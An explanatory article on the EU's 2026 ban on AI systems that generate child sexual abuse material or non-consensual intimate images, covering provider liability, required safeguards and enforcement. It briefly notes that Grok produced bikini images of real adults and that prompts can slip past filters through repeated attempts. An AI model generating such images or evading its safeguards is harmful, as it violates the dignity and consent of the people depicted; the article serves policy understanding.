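European law now requires providers to have adequate safeguards against one type of image. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, and can also apply to general-purpose image generators.

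A provider breaks the law if it offers a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the law if the following are both true:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from reports.

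A single miss therefore doesn't make a generator illegal. But a provider that ignores reports of a prompt that gets past its filters could be in legal trouble, even if those filters did well in tests before launch.

An explanatory passage in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material, and take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them.

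The word "demonstrably" makes measurement important. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, says the practical question for general-purpose tools is whether their safeguards are adequate and whether the provider can show it. It also suggests that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show this. A licence that tells users to run a filter, like the one for FLUX.2-dev, may therefore not be enough on its own. Open-source releases are not exempt from the law, but how they are distributed affects which corrections are considered reasonable.

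The law sets no maximum miss rate. While lawmakers were still negotiating, Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* criticised the proposals for not specifying which measures would be sufficient, and called for outside experts to be able to verify providers' claims. The final text explains "adequate" but doesn't specify how often a request must succeed for the result to be "reproducible". A request that succeeds once in 100 attempts will usually fail in a test that tries it only once, but a user who keeps trying will probably succeed eventually.

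The ban on intimate images is also narrower than many companies' own policies. It covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made of adults. An operator that wants to stop those needs its own rule. Users break the law only if they are trying to make the banned material.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. It has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks. A filter inside a general-purpose generator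 has no effect there.
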